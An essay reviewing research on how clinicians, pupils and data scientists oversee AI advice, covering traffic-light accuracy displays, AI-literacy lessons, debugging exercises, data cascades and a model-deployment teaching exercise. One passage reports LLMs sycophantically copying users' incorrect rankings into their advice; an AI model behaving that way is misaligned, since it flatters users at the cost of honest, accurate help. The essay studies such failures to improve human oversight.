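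Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 80%. Ratings of 50%, 60% and 70% average 60%, so the light would be red. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% average 95%, so it would be orange. A single doubtful rating therefore prevents a green light but doesn't guarantee a red one.

Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the previous trial, although the model had changed and the comparison is rough. The confidence interval includes gains too small to matter much. The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong recommendations. If the whole gain came from the wrong ones, it would be about 15 points on those vignettes, but some of it could have come from doctors who trusted a good recommendation more because the light was green.

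I suspect the display would help less with an LLM's own errors. In the trial, people had put a mistake into the advice, and another LLM reading the same case had a good chance of detecting it. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, Claude and Gemini may well make the same one, since developers train these models on similar text. One of the three raters was also the model that had produced the recommendations. The light could therefore turn green next to a wrong diagnosis, which would be worse than having no light.

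The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show which helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed doctors which recommendations to doubt. A general accuracy figure can't do that, and any figure above 50% would have overstated how reliable the advice was in this trial.

### Changing the display or teaching the doctor

Every participant in the traffic-light trial had some training, so the trial shows only that a display can help doctors who have already taken a course, not that a display works better than teaching. A display would certainly take doctors less time than a 20-hour course, but someone has to build the warning and keep checking that it is accurate.

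Other displays have done less well. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who went through a step meant to match their trust to the AI's accuracy diagnosed no more accurately than those who skipped it. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers suggest that the step failed partly because physicians had no material or warning to help them judge whether they were trusting the AI too much. The traffic light gave such a warning, which may be why it did better.

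Showing doctors an explanation of the AI's advice has not reliably helped them find its flaws. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice, and another in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites work in which explanations increased acceptance whether the recommendation was right or wrong. An LLM can write a persuasive explanation for a right or wrong answer, so doctors can't judge the answer by how good the explanation sounds.

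Making errors easier to correct may help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra effort. If a doctor can accept a diagnosis with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, a hospital could remove the form, which requires no training.

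According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggested using both approaches, by showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reasons, and also making them feel accountable for their decisions. It would be sensible to use the display to flag doubtful recommendations and teaching to prepare doctors for errors that the display misses. It is still unclear whether the combination is worth the cost.

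### A more decisive trial

A trial could answer that question by varying the teaching and the traffic-light display independently. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to take the course before or after the test, and randomly show the display to half of each group. Some experiments already randomise the teaching.

| | Plain recommendations | Recommendations with a traffic light |
|---|---|---|
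| Course after the test | Neither | Display alone |
| Course before the test | Teaching alone | Both |

Everyone would eventually get the course, which should make recruitment easier. Comparing teaching alone with display alone would show which works better, and the last group would show whether doing both is worthwhile.

Each doctor should see some vignettes with correct AI advice, some with wrong advice and some with none, and every vignette should appear in all three forms across the trial. Researchers could then separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of good advice, and they would notice if a course made doctors reject correct advice. Alternatively, doctors could commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure for this design, which counts how often wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. But writing down a diagnosis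 first may itself protect doctors from automation bias, so researchers would unintentionally be testing an extra safeguard.

The wrong advice should consist of mistakes that a current model has really made, and it should appear in far fewer than half the cases. Rarer errors require a larger trial. Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, each doctor sees 20 recommendations, and the researchers want to detect an improvement from 62% to 76% in correct diagnoses when the advice is wrong. They would need about 170 answers to cases with wrong advice from each group, doctors who took the course and doctors who did not. Each doctor would give two such answers, so the trial would need about 170 doctors in total, nearly four times as many as the trial with planted errors, and somewhat more because answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. Detecting a difference between teaching alone and display alone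 would require even more doctors.

At 12 minutes each, 20 vignettes with AI advice would also take four hours, and any vignettes without advice would add to that. Spreading them over several sessions would be easier on the doctors, and holding the last session six months after the course would show whether they still caught as many errors.

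## Experiments that test the teaching itself

All the doctors in the Pakistan trials had been taught, but several teams have compared taught and untaught people, mostly school pupils and paid online participants. Each result needs to include both how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, to show whether a lesson did more than make them suspicious.

### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

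Two recent experiments with school pupils seem to conflict on whether a brief lesson helps. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) found no significant fall in over-reliance among Estonian 18-year-olds who were given a text about ChatGPT. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found that pupils who attended a workshop at a French middle school used an LLM more carefully.

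The Estonian text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text. It described ChatGPT's main limitations, with screenshots of real errors, and gave advice on using it. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The control group read only the opening section, which introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. Both groups then worked through eight maths puzzles written for pupils about four years younger. Each puzzle came with a real GPT-4o answer, and four of the eight were wrong. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined picked one of four other answers.

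The 19 taught pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the 17 untaught pupils, a gap that could easily be chance. They also rejected more of the right answers (36.8% compared with 19.1%), which is harder to put down to chance (p = 0.025). In total, taught pupils made the wrong choice on about 3.4 of the eight puzzles and untaught pupils on 3.0.

The paper's title claims more than a study of 36 pupils can show. From the averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru report, the 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Researchers would need roughly 500 pupils to have a good chance of detecting a true fall of 7 points. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. This removed some of the least careful pupils from the taught group, which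 if anything should have made the lesson look more effective.

The text may simply have made pupils distrust ChatGPT, which would fit the figures fairly well. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance fell by 7 points in their sample, and the interval is wide enough to include a fall as large as the 18-point rise in rejected right answers. The lesson didn't make pupils visibly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Untaught pupils accepted right answers 25 points more often than wrong ones, and taught pupils less than 15 points more often.

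Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected 69 wrong answers and then solved the puzzle 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. They couldn't learn the mathematics they needed from a text about ChatGPT. Thinking for longer didn't clearly help either. Pupils who spent more time on the puzzles with wrong answers accepted fewer of those answers, but pupils who spent more time on the puzzles with right answers rejected more of them.

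The taught pupils rated themselves better informed than the control group did about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Perhaps they already knew that ChatGPT could be wrong and didn't need to read it in the text.

In the two-hour French workshop, Clerc and colleagues taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how LLMs generate text and why a fluent answer may be incomplete or incorrect. The pupils discussed faulty responses as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of them worked on six science problems with a chatbot, as did 40 pupils who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed and three left out something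 important, but nobody told the pupils this.

Accepting an incomplete prompt is roughly comparable to accepting a wrong answer, and rejecting a complete prompt to rejecting a right answer.

| | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Estonia: right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| France: incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| France: complete prompts rejected | 25.6% | 20.8% |

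In both countries, the taught pupils accepted less of everything. In France, their acceptance dropped mainly for bad prompts, as it should, but the difference between the drops for bad and good prompts was not statistically significant. The workshop also did not clearly improve a combined measure of how well pupils told good prompts from bad ones.

The better evidence for the workshop is what pupils did after they had accepted a bad prompt. Taught pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgements about whether a response was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, so they seem to have been better at recognising a poor answer. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

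The Estonian pupils couldn't show any of these skills because they had only a screenshot and couldn't ask questions. The French study didn't count how often pupils adopted a wrong answer. Clerc and colleagues state that the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources or deciding when not to use AI. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. A short text did not measurably help pupils decide whether to accept a finished answer, while a longer lesson with practice probably helped them question a chatbot.

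The conclusion is only probable because Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable instead of assigning pupils at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test. If the classes that attended were better at science, or the absent pupils were less diligent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

In the French data, pupils' self-ratings, such as their familiarity with AI and trust in it, had almost no correlation with their marks (r = 0.01) and didn't reliably predict how they handled the prompts. Many surveys ask people how well they understand AI, but an evaluation that relied on such ratings would have missed most of what the workshop changed.

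Teaching people to write better prompts can also improve the advice before anyone has to judge it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied the tendency of LLMs to agree with users who are wrong. After users were taught AI literacy and prompting, the LLM copied their incorrect rankings less often and gave better advice. Their mistakes still sometimes appeared in its responses, and when they did, both the advice and the users' final work were worse. This teaching can improve advice only from systems that users can prompt, so it would not improve a sepsis score shown to a nurse.

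### Warnings about machine learning

Before chatbots were common, researchers tested lessons about simpler models, such as programs that sort cases into two categories. In 2021 Chiang and Yin gave people a brief lesson on dataset shift. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju report in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) that the lesson reduced over-reliance on the model when the data were unfamiliar. They don't describe any effect on how often people rejected correct advice, so it isn't clear whether people became more discerning or only more suspicious. Chiang and Yin concluded from their next study, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), that tutorials in the right form can help "some people" rely on models more appropriately.

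Morrill and Noetel reported the most favourable result for a short text in 2023. Their five-minute lesson on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, according to Puppart and Aru. This seems to conflict with the Estonian experiment, which used a lesson of about the same length. Differences in the participants and the AI systems may explain some of the conflict. Morrill and Noetel taught university students rather than school pupils, and Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. With only 36 Estonian pupils, chance could also explain much of the disagreement about over-reliance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the under-reliance results, which went in opposite directions.

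Some researchers have tried reminders at the moment of use, which take no teaching time. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2024) added a disclaimer telling people to verify the LLM's output. With the disclaimer, fewer people who had to estimate a number adopted the LLM's figure with little or no change. Puppart and Aru credit the disclaimer with making people less likely both to follow bad advice and to reject good advice. The evidence for the second effect is thin, because one measure of how readily people followed good advice rose only from 0.66 to 0.71, which could be chance.

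Urging people to be sceptical, which still leaves them to work out which advice is bad, has done worse. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked participants to classify images with the help of AI advice that deteriorated during the experiment. Even so, a call for distrust didn't improve performance and tended to reduce it, according to TRR 318, the Paderborn research centre behind the study.

People may also ignore a warning they understand. In the *Misplaced Trust* (2020) experiment, participants followed a system's incorrect recommendation even though they could usually do the task correctly by themselves. They had also seen that the system had very low confidence in the recommendation, and they had the expertise to interpret this. Lack of knowledge can't be the reason in such cases, so another lesson on what a confidence score means is unlikely to help much.

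### Practice with feedback

If telling people about errors does little, having them practice on examples might do more. Researchers have tried this in several experiments, with different aims for the practice.

Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used a model as a source of material for teaching people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A model can learn which words are typical of fakes, and the tutorial taught participants these patterns. They found it useful but often couldn't see why a particular word should suggest deception. They trusted the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, which is encouraging, although rating trust is different from deciding whether to follow advice. Tutorials like this mainly teach the task itself. This is useful because, as the Estonian puzzles showed,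 an overseer who can't do the task has little to replace a rejected answer with.

He and colleagues used a practice tutorial to correct people's opinion of their own ability. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice. People who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI, presumably because they thought they knew better. In the tutorial, participants answered questions and then saw the correct answers, with an explanation of any mistakes. The tutorial also showed them that the AI's advice could be wrong.

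The teaching made people's view of their own performance more accurate, but it did not significantly improve their reliance on the AI overall. Participants who had overestimated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underestimated themselves came to rely on it less appropriately and performed worse. He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought and then wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI.

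Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, as it could among the weakest students at MaineHealth. A fair comparison would therefore use people who misjudged themselves in the same way but had no tutorial. If the split is real, it is a problem for any course that gives everyone the same lesson.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports the most direct test of learning from a model's mistakes, a debugging exercise. Its 234 online participants had to detect fake hotel reviews. For each review, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They did ten reviews this way, followed by eight practice reviews and ten more. The advice was right for eight reviews in each set of ten.

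During practice, participants in the debugging groups decided whether the advice was correct and adjusted the highlighted words they thought were misleading. After each review, they learned whether they had been right. The control group saw the same eight reviews without feedback.

He and colleagues measured reliance in cases where the participant's first answer and the AI's advice differed. Since a review is either genuine or fake, one of the two must be right.

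| Debugging groups | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant wrong at first: kept the wrong answer | 62% | 70% |
| AI wrong, participant right at first: switched to the wrong answer | 36% | 39% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

Every figure moved in the wrong direction. A rough calculation shows how many correct answers people lost by sticking with their own. If people working alone are right about 55% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then in 100 reviews both will be right in 44, only the AI in 36 and only the person in 11. At the rates before practice, a reviewer would get 44 + 38% of 36 + 64% of 11, or about 65 correct answers. At the rates after practice, she would get about 62. If she had accepted the advice every time, she would have got 80.

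These participants trusted the AI too little. On average they guessed that about 5.8 of every ten pieces of its advice were correct, when eight were. In the practice that followed, the AI was wrong in four cases out of eight. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. Reliance on correct advice fell most in the group that saw the worst examples first. *Knowing About Knowing* describes a similar, well-known tendency called algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

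The exercise may not have caused the decline, however. He and colleagues compared the change from the first set to the second across all the groups, including the control group, and found no significant difference. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so some may have been tired by the end. Still, the experiment produced no evidence that debugging helped.

An older experiment with machine operators had a better result. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Trainees who saw the aid fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

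Bahner and colleagues measured checking, which may explain part of the contrast with the debugging exercise. Their operators could look up system readings to see whether a diagnosis was right. More checking needn't lead to more rejections of correct advice, since a check can also confirm it. Participants judging hotel reviews had only the text, a few highlighted words and some guidelines, so they couldn't find out whether the writer had stayed at the hotel. A participant who became more suspicious could do little but return to her own first answer.

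### Knowing which cases to doubt

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people the strengths and weaknesses of one particular model. Their method looks for groups of cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they otherwise would. An LLM describes each group in words, and people learn these descriptions during onboarding, before they start work. In this kind of onboarding, people typically make predictions on selected examples, get feedback and learn a rule. Mozannar and colleagues reported that the method can make people and AI more accurate together, based on studies of object detection in images and question answering.

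A hypothetical example shows what a lesson like this could add to general advice. A model reads 100 chest X-rays. It correctly reads 95% of the 80 taken in the radiology department, but only 40% of the 20 taken at the bedside with a portable machine. A doctor without the model correctly reads 70% of either kind. She has time to replace the model's reading with her own on 20 images. After a general lesson, she knows that the model makes mistakes but not where, so she spreads her 20 readings evenly over both kinds of image. After a specific lesson, she reads the portable images herself.

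| Images on which the doctor uses her own reading | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 20 spread evenly over both kinds | 19 |
| The 20 portable images | 10 |

The doctor is equally distrustful in both cases, but general distrust leaves more errors than blind acceptance, while specific distrust removes over a third of them. Specific distrust helps only if she is better than the model on the images it reads badly. If she were right about only 40% of the portable images, she would gain nothing from knowing that the model reads them badly.

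This distinction explains the experiments better than the division between telling and practice does. Chiang and Yin's brief 2021 lesson relied on telling, but it gave people a recognisable sign to look for, data unlike the training data. The debugging exercise used feedback on one specific model, but He and colleagues mainly wanted it to teach two general facts, that the advice isn't always correct and that the highlighted words aren't always informative. People who learn only these facts have reason to trust the model less on every review. Morrill and Noetel's text is an exception, since it seems to have reduced both errors with general content. The experiments are also too few and too different from each other to rule out other explanations.

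Specific lessons take more work to prepare than general ones, because somebody has to find the model's weak spots first. Hospitals can sometimes do this. Tests of the second Epic sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, for example, showed that it was weakest in intensive care, and a nurse could learn that in a minute. The lesson would go out of date if Epic changed the model or the hospital retuned it. Teaching people about a weak spot also doesn't help if they can't recognise when it applies. If a model were less accurate for patients with an undiagnosed kidney disease, nobody could tell at the bedside which patients had it.

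It is even less certain how long any of these lessons last. Puppart and Aru tested their pupils minutes after the text, and in both of its experiments He's team tested people in the same session as the practice. The French pupils were tested after two days, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies of retention. An immediate test probably favours a warning, because it is still fresh in people's minds. A nurse who takes a course in September may not see a serious error by the model until spring.

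### From volunteers to clinicians

Results from volunteers might not apply to clinicians, who know much more about their task. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on tutoring decisions. When participants saw only the AI's suggested label and that label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. The two groups didn't differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors seem to have been better at resisting bad advice. Their advantage was modest and disappeared in one condition where the AI gave its reasoning.

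Clinicians don't reliably act on warnings either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. If this holds more widely, telling hospital staff that a model sometimes makes mistakes is unlikely to do much to stop them from following its incorrect advice.

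Other evidence suggests that professionals may make the opposite error and trust models too little. *Knowing About Knowing* cites work in which experts discounted advice from algorithms more than lay people did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and cases in which trust dropped sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected limits. A lesson full of striking failures would suit staff who accept everything, but it could make staff who already ignore most alerts rely on the model even less, as the debugging exercise may have done with the hotel reviewers. A hospital would do well to find out which error its staff are making before it chooses the lesson.

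Some evidence suggests that clinicians who know more about machine learning behave differently. Puppart and Aru cite a study of antidepressant choice by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment matching the AI's recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar. But the study did not assign clinicians their level of familiarity, and the familiar ones may have been more experienced or more confident in general. Agreeing less often with the AI is also an improvement only if its recommendations were wrong.

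The older experiments also used different technology. Most gave people a label or a score, whereas a doctor using an LLM reads several fluent paragraphs. Sánchez thinks confident language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tests this directly. The prompting skills taught in the French workshop would help a doctor use an LLM, while the lesson on dataset shift might be more useful to someone using a sepsis score.

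A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to a lesson would be more conclusive than any comparison of this kind, but such trials seem to be rare. Medical authors are still at the stage of recommending the teaching. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations, as Burk-Rafel and Wachter do. It also recommends that clinicians pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, these clinicians could check the output by examining the patient again or ordering a lactate test. A trial of the simulations should record how often they make such checks and whether they still act on the model's correct alerts.

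## What data scientists miss: interviews, surveys and course reviews

Data scientists have usually studied how training works, but they still need lessons about a model's limits because judging whether a model is safe to use is a different skill from training one. If they misread the counts that reveal dataset shift or bad calibration, or never collect them, probably nobody else will notice the problem.

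### Charts that data scientists misread

Data scientists can look for faults in a model with interpretability tools, which show which inputs influence its predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well this works with two such tools. One builds a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can inspect every curve. The other, SHAP, takes a model too complex to read and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

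The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted these problems in 1994 US census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The models learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid.

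Eleven data scientists each received one tool, a printed tutorial on it, and questions that led them to each of six problems. They noticed 2.5 of the problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Ten doubted that a model from 1994 would work today, but a question had asked them about that directly. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

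Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed about half of them nonsensical charts, with the input names swapped so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but didn't rate it as less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the charts.

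Rating a model in a questionnaire has no consequences, and people who had to answer for a real launch might be more careful. As in the Pakistan trials, everyone had some teaching, so the study can't show whether tutorials help. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more sceptical of the model. The link between experience and scepticism was weak (a correlation of −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call it strong. In a later study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners used a different tool successfully but struggled with background ideas, such as how common each outcome was to begin with. Someone unsure about that will also misjudge how many of a model's alerts are false.

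### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines real faults rather than planted ones like those in Kaur and colleagues' study. It draws on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the US and four African countries who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection. The paper defines a data cascade as a problem in the data that causes further problems later, often after the model is in use. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

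One team trained a model to detect eye disease on clean images, and it failed in use when specks of dust appeared on the images. Cascades of this kind, in which the physical world differed from the training data, were the most common, and some took two or three years to appear. Others arose because practitioners didn't understand the field they were working in, because the people collecting the data had no reason to do it carefully, or because nobody had written down how the data were collected.

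The practitioners typically had at least one degree in an AI-related field and more than four years' experience, but their courses had used small, tidy datasets and concentrated on models. They had learned little about collecting and documenting data, training the people who label it, or handling live data from a system in use. A US academic told the researchers that computer scientists receive no training in data collection and don't actively think about it.

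The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, kept clear records about their data, monitored new data as it arrived and worked closely with people who knew the field. A course could teach these habits, although these teams may also have had more time and money. The 92% is the share of interviewees who recalled a problem, not a failure rate for AI projects. Sambasivan and colleagues found some participants through personal contacts and did the interviews in 2020, before LLMs were widely used.

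### What a data scientist doesn't know about a clinic

Someone who has never worked in a hospital may not realize that staff make medical records while busy treating patients, and that they decide what to measure and for how long. One practitioner in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that 25% to 30% of the recordings received were under ten minutes and useless for analysis, because the doctors hadn't wanted to run the test for longer. The practitioner's team had to explain to a doctor why the length mattered. A missing result is also easy to misread, because the doctor may have thought the test unnecessary or the patient may have left before anyone could do it.

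A label is the answer that a model learns to predict for each training case. Labels can be wrong in ways that only people in the field would know. Another Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and the patrollers who received its predictions said the locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Medical labels have a similar gap when a diagnosis depends on a test, because doctors don't test everyone.

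A hypothetical model for detecting blood clots in the lung shows how much this can matter. The data scientist labels a past patient as having had a clot if the hospital's billing records contain the code for one. The code appears only if a doctor ordered a scan that showed the clot. Suppose 1,000 patients who speak the doctors' language and 1,000 who need an interpreter arrive with similar symptoms, and 100 in each group have a clot. Doctors get a fuller history from the first group and scan 80 of the 100 patients with clots, but only 40 of the 100 in the second group.

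The model learns to recognise the kind of patient doctors scan. Suppose it flags three-quarters of the clots with a billing code in both groups, but only a quarter of the clots that doctors never scanned.

| Per 1,000 patients | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 100 | 100 |
| Clots with a billing code | 80 | 40 |
| Coded clots that the model flags | 60 | 30 |
| Uncoded clots that the model flags | 5 | 15 |
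| Sensitivity according to the codes | 75% | 75% |
| True sensitivity | 65% | 45% |

The model misses 35 clots in the first group and 55 in the second, but even a data scientist who carefully compared the groups would find nothing wrong, because the model appears to work equally well for both when judged against the billing codes. The codes also make 15 correct warnings in the second group look like false alarms. If the data scientist adjusted the model to produce fewer false alarms, it might miss even more clots.

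A doctor could probably have spotted the flaw by asking which patients get a scan. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would have the same gap. The data scientist would need different information, which could come from following up a random sample of patients who had no scan to see whether doctors found a clot in the next three months.

Data scientists also need to know what happens after an alert. For *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven clinical and technical staff at a data science centre run by two Boston hospitals. Like critics of the first Epic model, they stress that a sepsis alert must reach the doctor before she notices the problem herself. They also describe a failure that accuracy figures would not include. If the software crashes, a doctor who is used to it may keep waiting for a result, because there is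 no standard way to tell her that none is coming.

Acting on an alert can also change the record that data scientists later use to judge it. If a doctor responds to a correct alert and prevents the patient from deteriorating, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. With the clot model, doctors would scan more of the patients it flagged and find more clots among them. A new version trained on those records would be even more likely to miss the kinds of patient that the first version missed.

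### What their courses cover

*More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) reviewed 31 US university courses on AI ethics and 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics. Bias appeared in 87% of the ethics courses, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. The technical courses mostly covered bias, fairness and privacy, and only one included the ethics of data collection. An earlier review that the paper cites found that only 12% of technical courses mentioned an ethical topic.

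These figures come from a small and selective sample. The ethics syllabuses came largely from teachers who had shared them online, and the technical courses from highly ranked departments. Ethics is also only partly relevant to oversight. A class on bias might teach students to compare a model's accuracy across groups, but a course on robot rights could involve no model testing.

Health AI programmes now commonly teach ethics, but fewer teach where data come from. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) covers 36 US programmes, of which 29 (81%) taught ethics. Only eight (22%) taught data provenance, meaning where a dataset came from and how people produced it. None of the seven master's degrees did. With so few programmes, the true share could plausibly be between 12% and 38%, but it is clearly lower than the share for ethics. Students need to learn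 about provenance to see why billing codes are a poor guide to who had a clot.

Reviews like these depend on what teachers choose to write down. They also depend on how reviewers read it, which is why *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used several evaluators' perspectives. Course reviews can't show whether graduates check their models more carefully. *We Are AI* (2025), which describes an open course on responsible AI, says that methods of teaching data scientists and other groups still need rigorous evaluation.

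### An exercise in deploying a model

Lu and colleagues recommend several checks before and after a hospital starts using a model, and a course could turn these into an exercise. For example, students could take a sepsis model trained on one hospital's records from 2021 to 2023 and test it on held-back records from those years, then on records from 2024, and then on a second hospital's records. If the results get worse, they have to find out whether the patients, the equipment or the way staff keep records has changed. Developers often don't publish results from more than one hospital. Of 130 AI medical devices approved in the US, 93 had no public report of testing at several sites, according to an analysis cited by Lu and colleagues.

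Next, students report the results by group, with the number of cases as well as the percentages. If a group has only 12 patients with sepsis and the model flags six of them, its measured sensitivity is 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 25% to 75%. Students should conclude that nobody yet knows how well the model works for that group, and that the hospital should collect more cases before relying on it for them.

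Students then decide in advance what would make them stop using the model. Suppose it produces 200 alerts a month, and 25% were correct in testing. They might stop using it if fewer than 15% of alerts, or 30, are correct in any month. A model that was working properly would almost never do that badly by chance. But at a small hospital with 20 alerts a month, a properly working model would fall below the same 15% threshold in about one month out of 11. That hospital should count its alerts over several months instead.

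Finally, students monitor the model through a simulated year. The teacher changes something in some months and nothing in others, without telling the students which.

| What the teacher changes | What the students can see | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 of 200 alerts are correct, down from 50 | Keep the model running |
| The laboratory renames a blood test | The model no longer receives the result | Stop the model and repair the input |
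| The hospital opens a cancer ward | Alerts are as accurate as before, but a sample of patients without alerts includes more missed cases | Retest the model on that ward and warn the staff |

The teacher can use the months without a change to test whether students would stop a sound model, and the new ward to test whether they look beyond the alerts. The teacher could then introduce an updated model and have students run it alongside the old one to find patients for whom the two give different predictions, as Lu and colleagues suggest for models with known weaknesses.

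A student who did well would show that she can make these checks, but her future employer might not give her the time or data to do so.

### Employers without the money or the motive

Incentives and resources may matter more than anything a course can teach. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at startups, a city government and other organisations with fewer resources than large technology companies. People at nearly every organisation were seriously worried about releasing a biased model, so a lecture on bias would have taught them little.

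Many of them lacked the means to act on that worry. A startup that analysed videos of dogs retrained its model whenever it collected new data, which sometimes made the model unpredictably worse. Large companies often deal with this by training several versions and keeping the best one, but the startup couldn't afford to. It decided to add new kinds of data only when users needed them, which made the model more predictable but could leave its biases in place for longer. Hopkins and Booth add that teams often use accuracy figures to satisfy investors and may therefore neglect the variety of their data. Sambasivan and colleagues heard similar accounts of pressure from clients, and also heard that people in the profession win jobs and prestige by building new models rather than by improving data.

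Several of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees also thought a biased model could be safe to use because a person could override it. One healthcare startup described its model's blind spots as low risk, since a mistake would mean a patient had a $300 procedure instead of a $50 to $60 one. The startup taught clinicians how to interpret the model's confidence scores when they began using it. Hopkins and Booth doubt that such teaching is enough to prevent misplaced trust. If developers check less because they expect clinicians to catch the errors, and clinicians assume the developers have already checked, both may miss errors that show up only in the counts.

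Seventeen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The same startup is also an example of why knowledge matters. Its training and test images came from the same devices, so its tests could miss a failure on any other device. Yet its chief operating officer believed that the company was protected from blind spots, partly because the devices were the same. A bigger budget alone wouldn't correct this mistake, but the first part of the deployment exercise might.

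Hospitals could change the incentives by refusing to buy a model without results from a later year and a second site. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools with no local testing, and those hospitals are not making this demand. A hospital would also need someone who knows which results to ask for and can tell whether they are good enough.

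## Staff who translate between clinicians and data scientists: field studies

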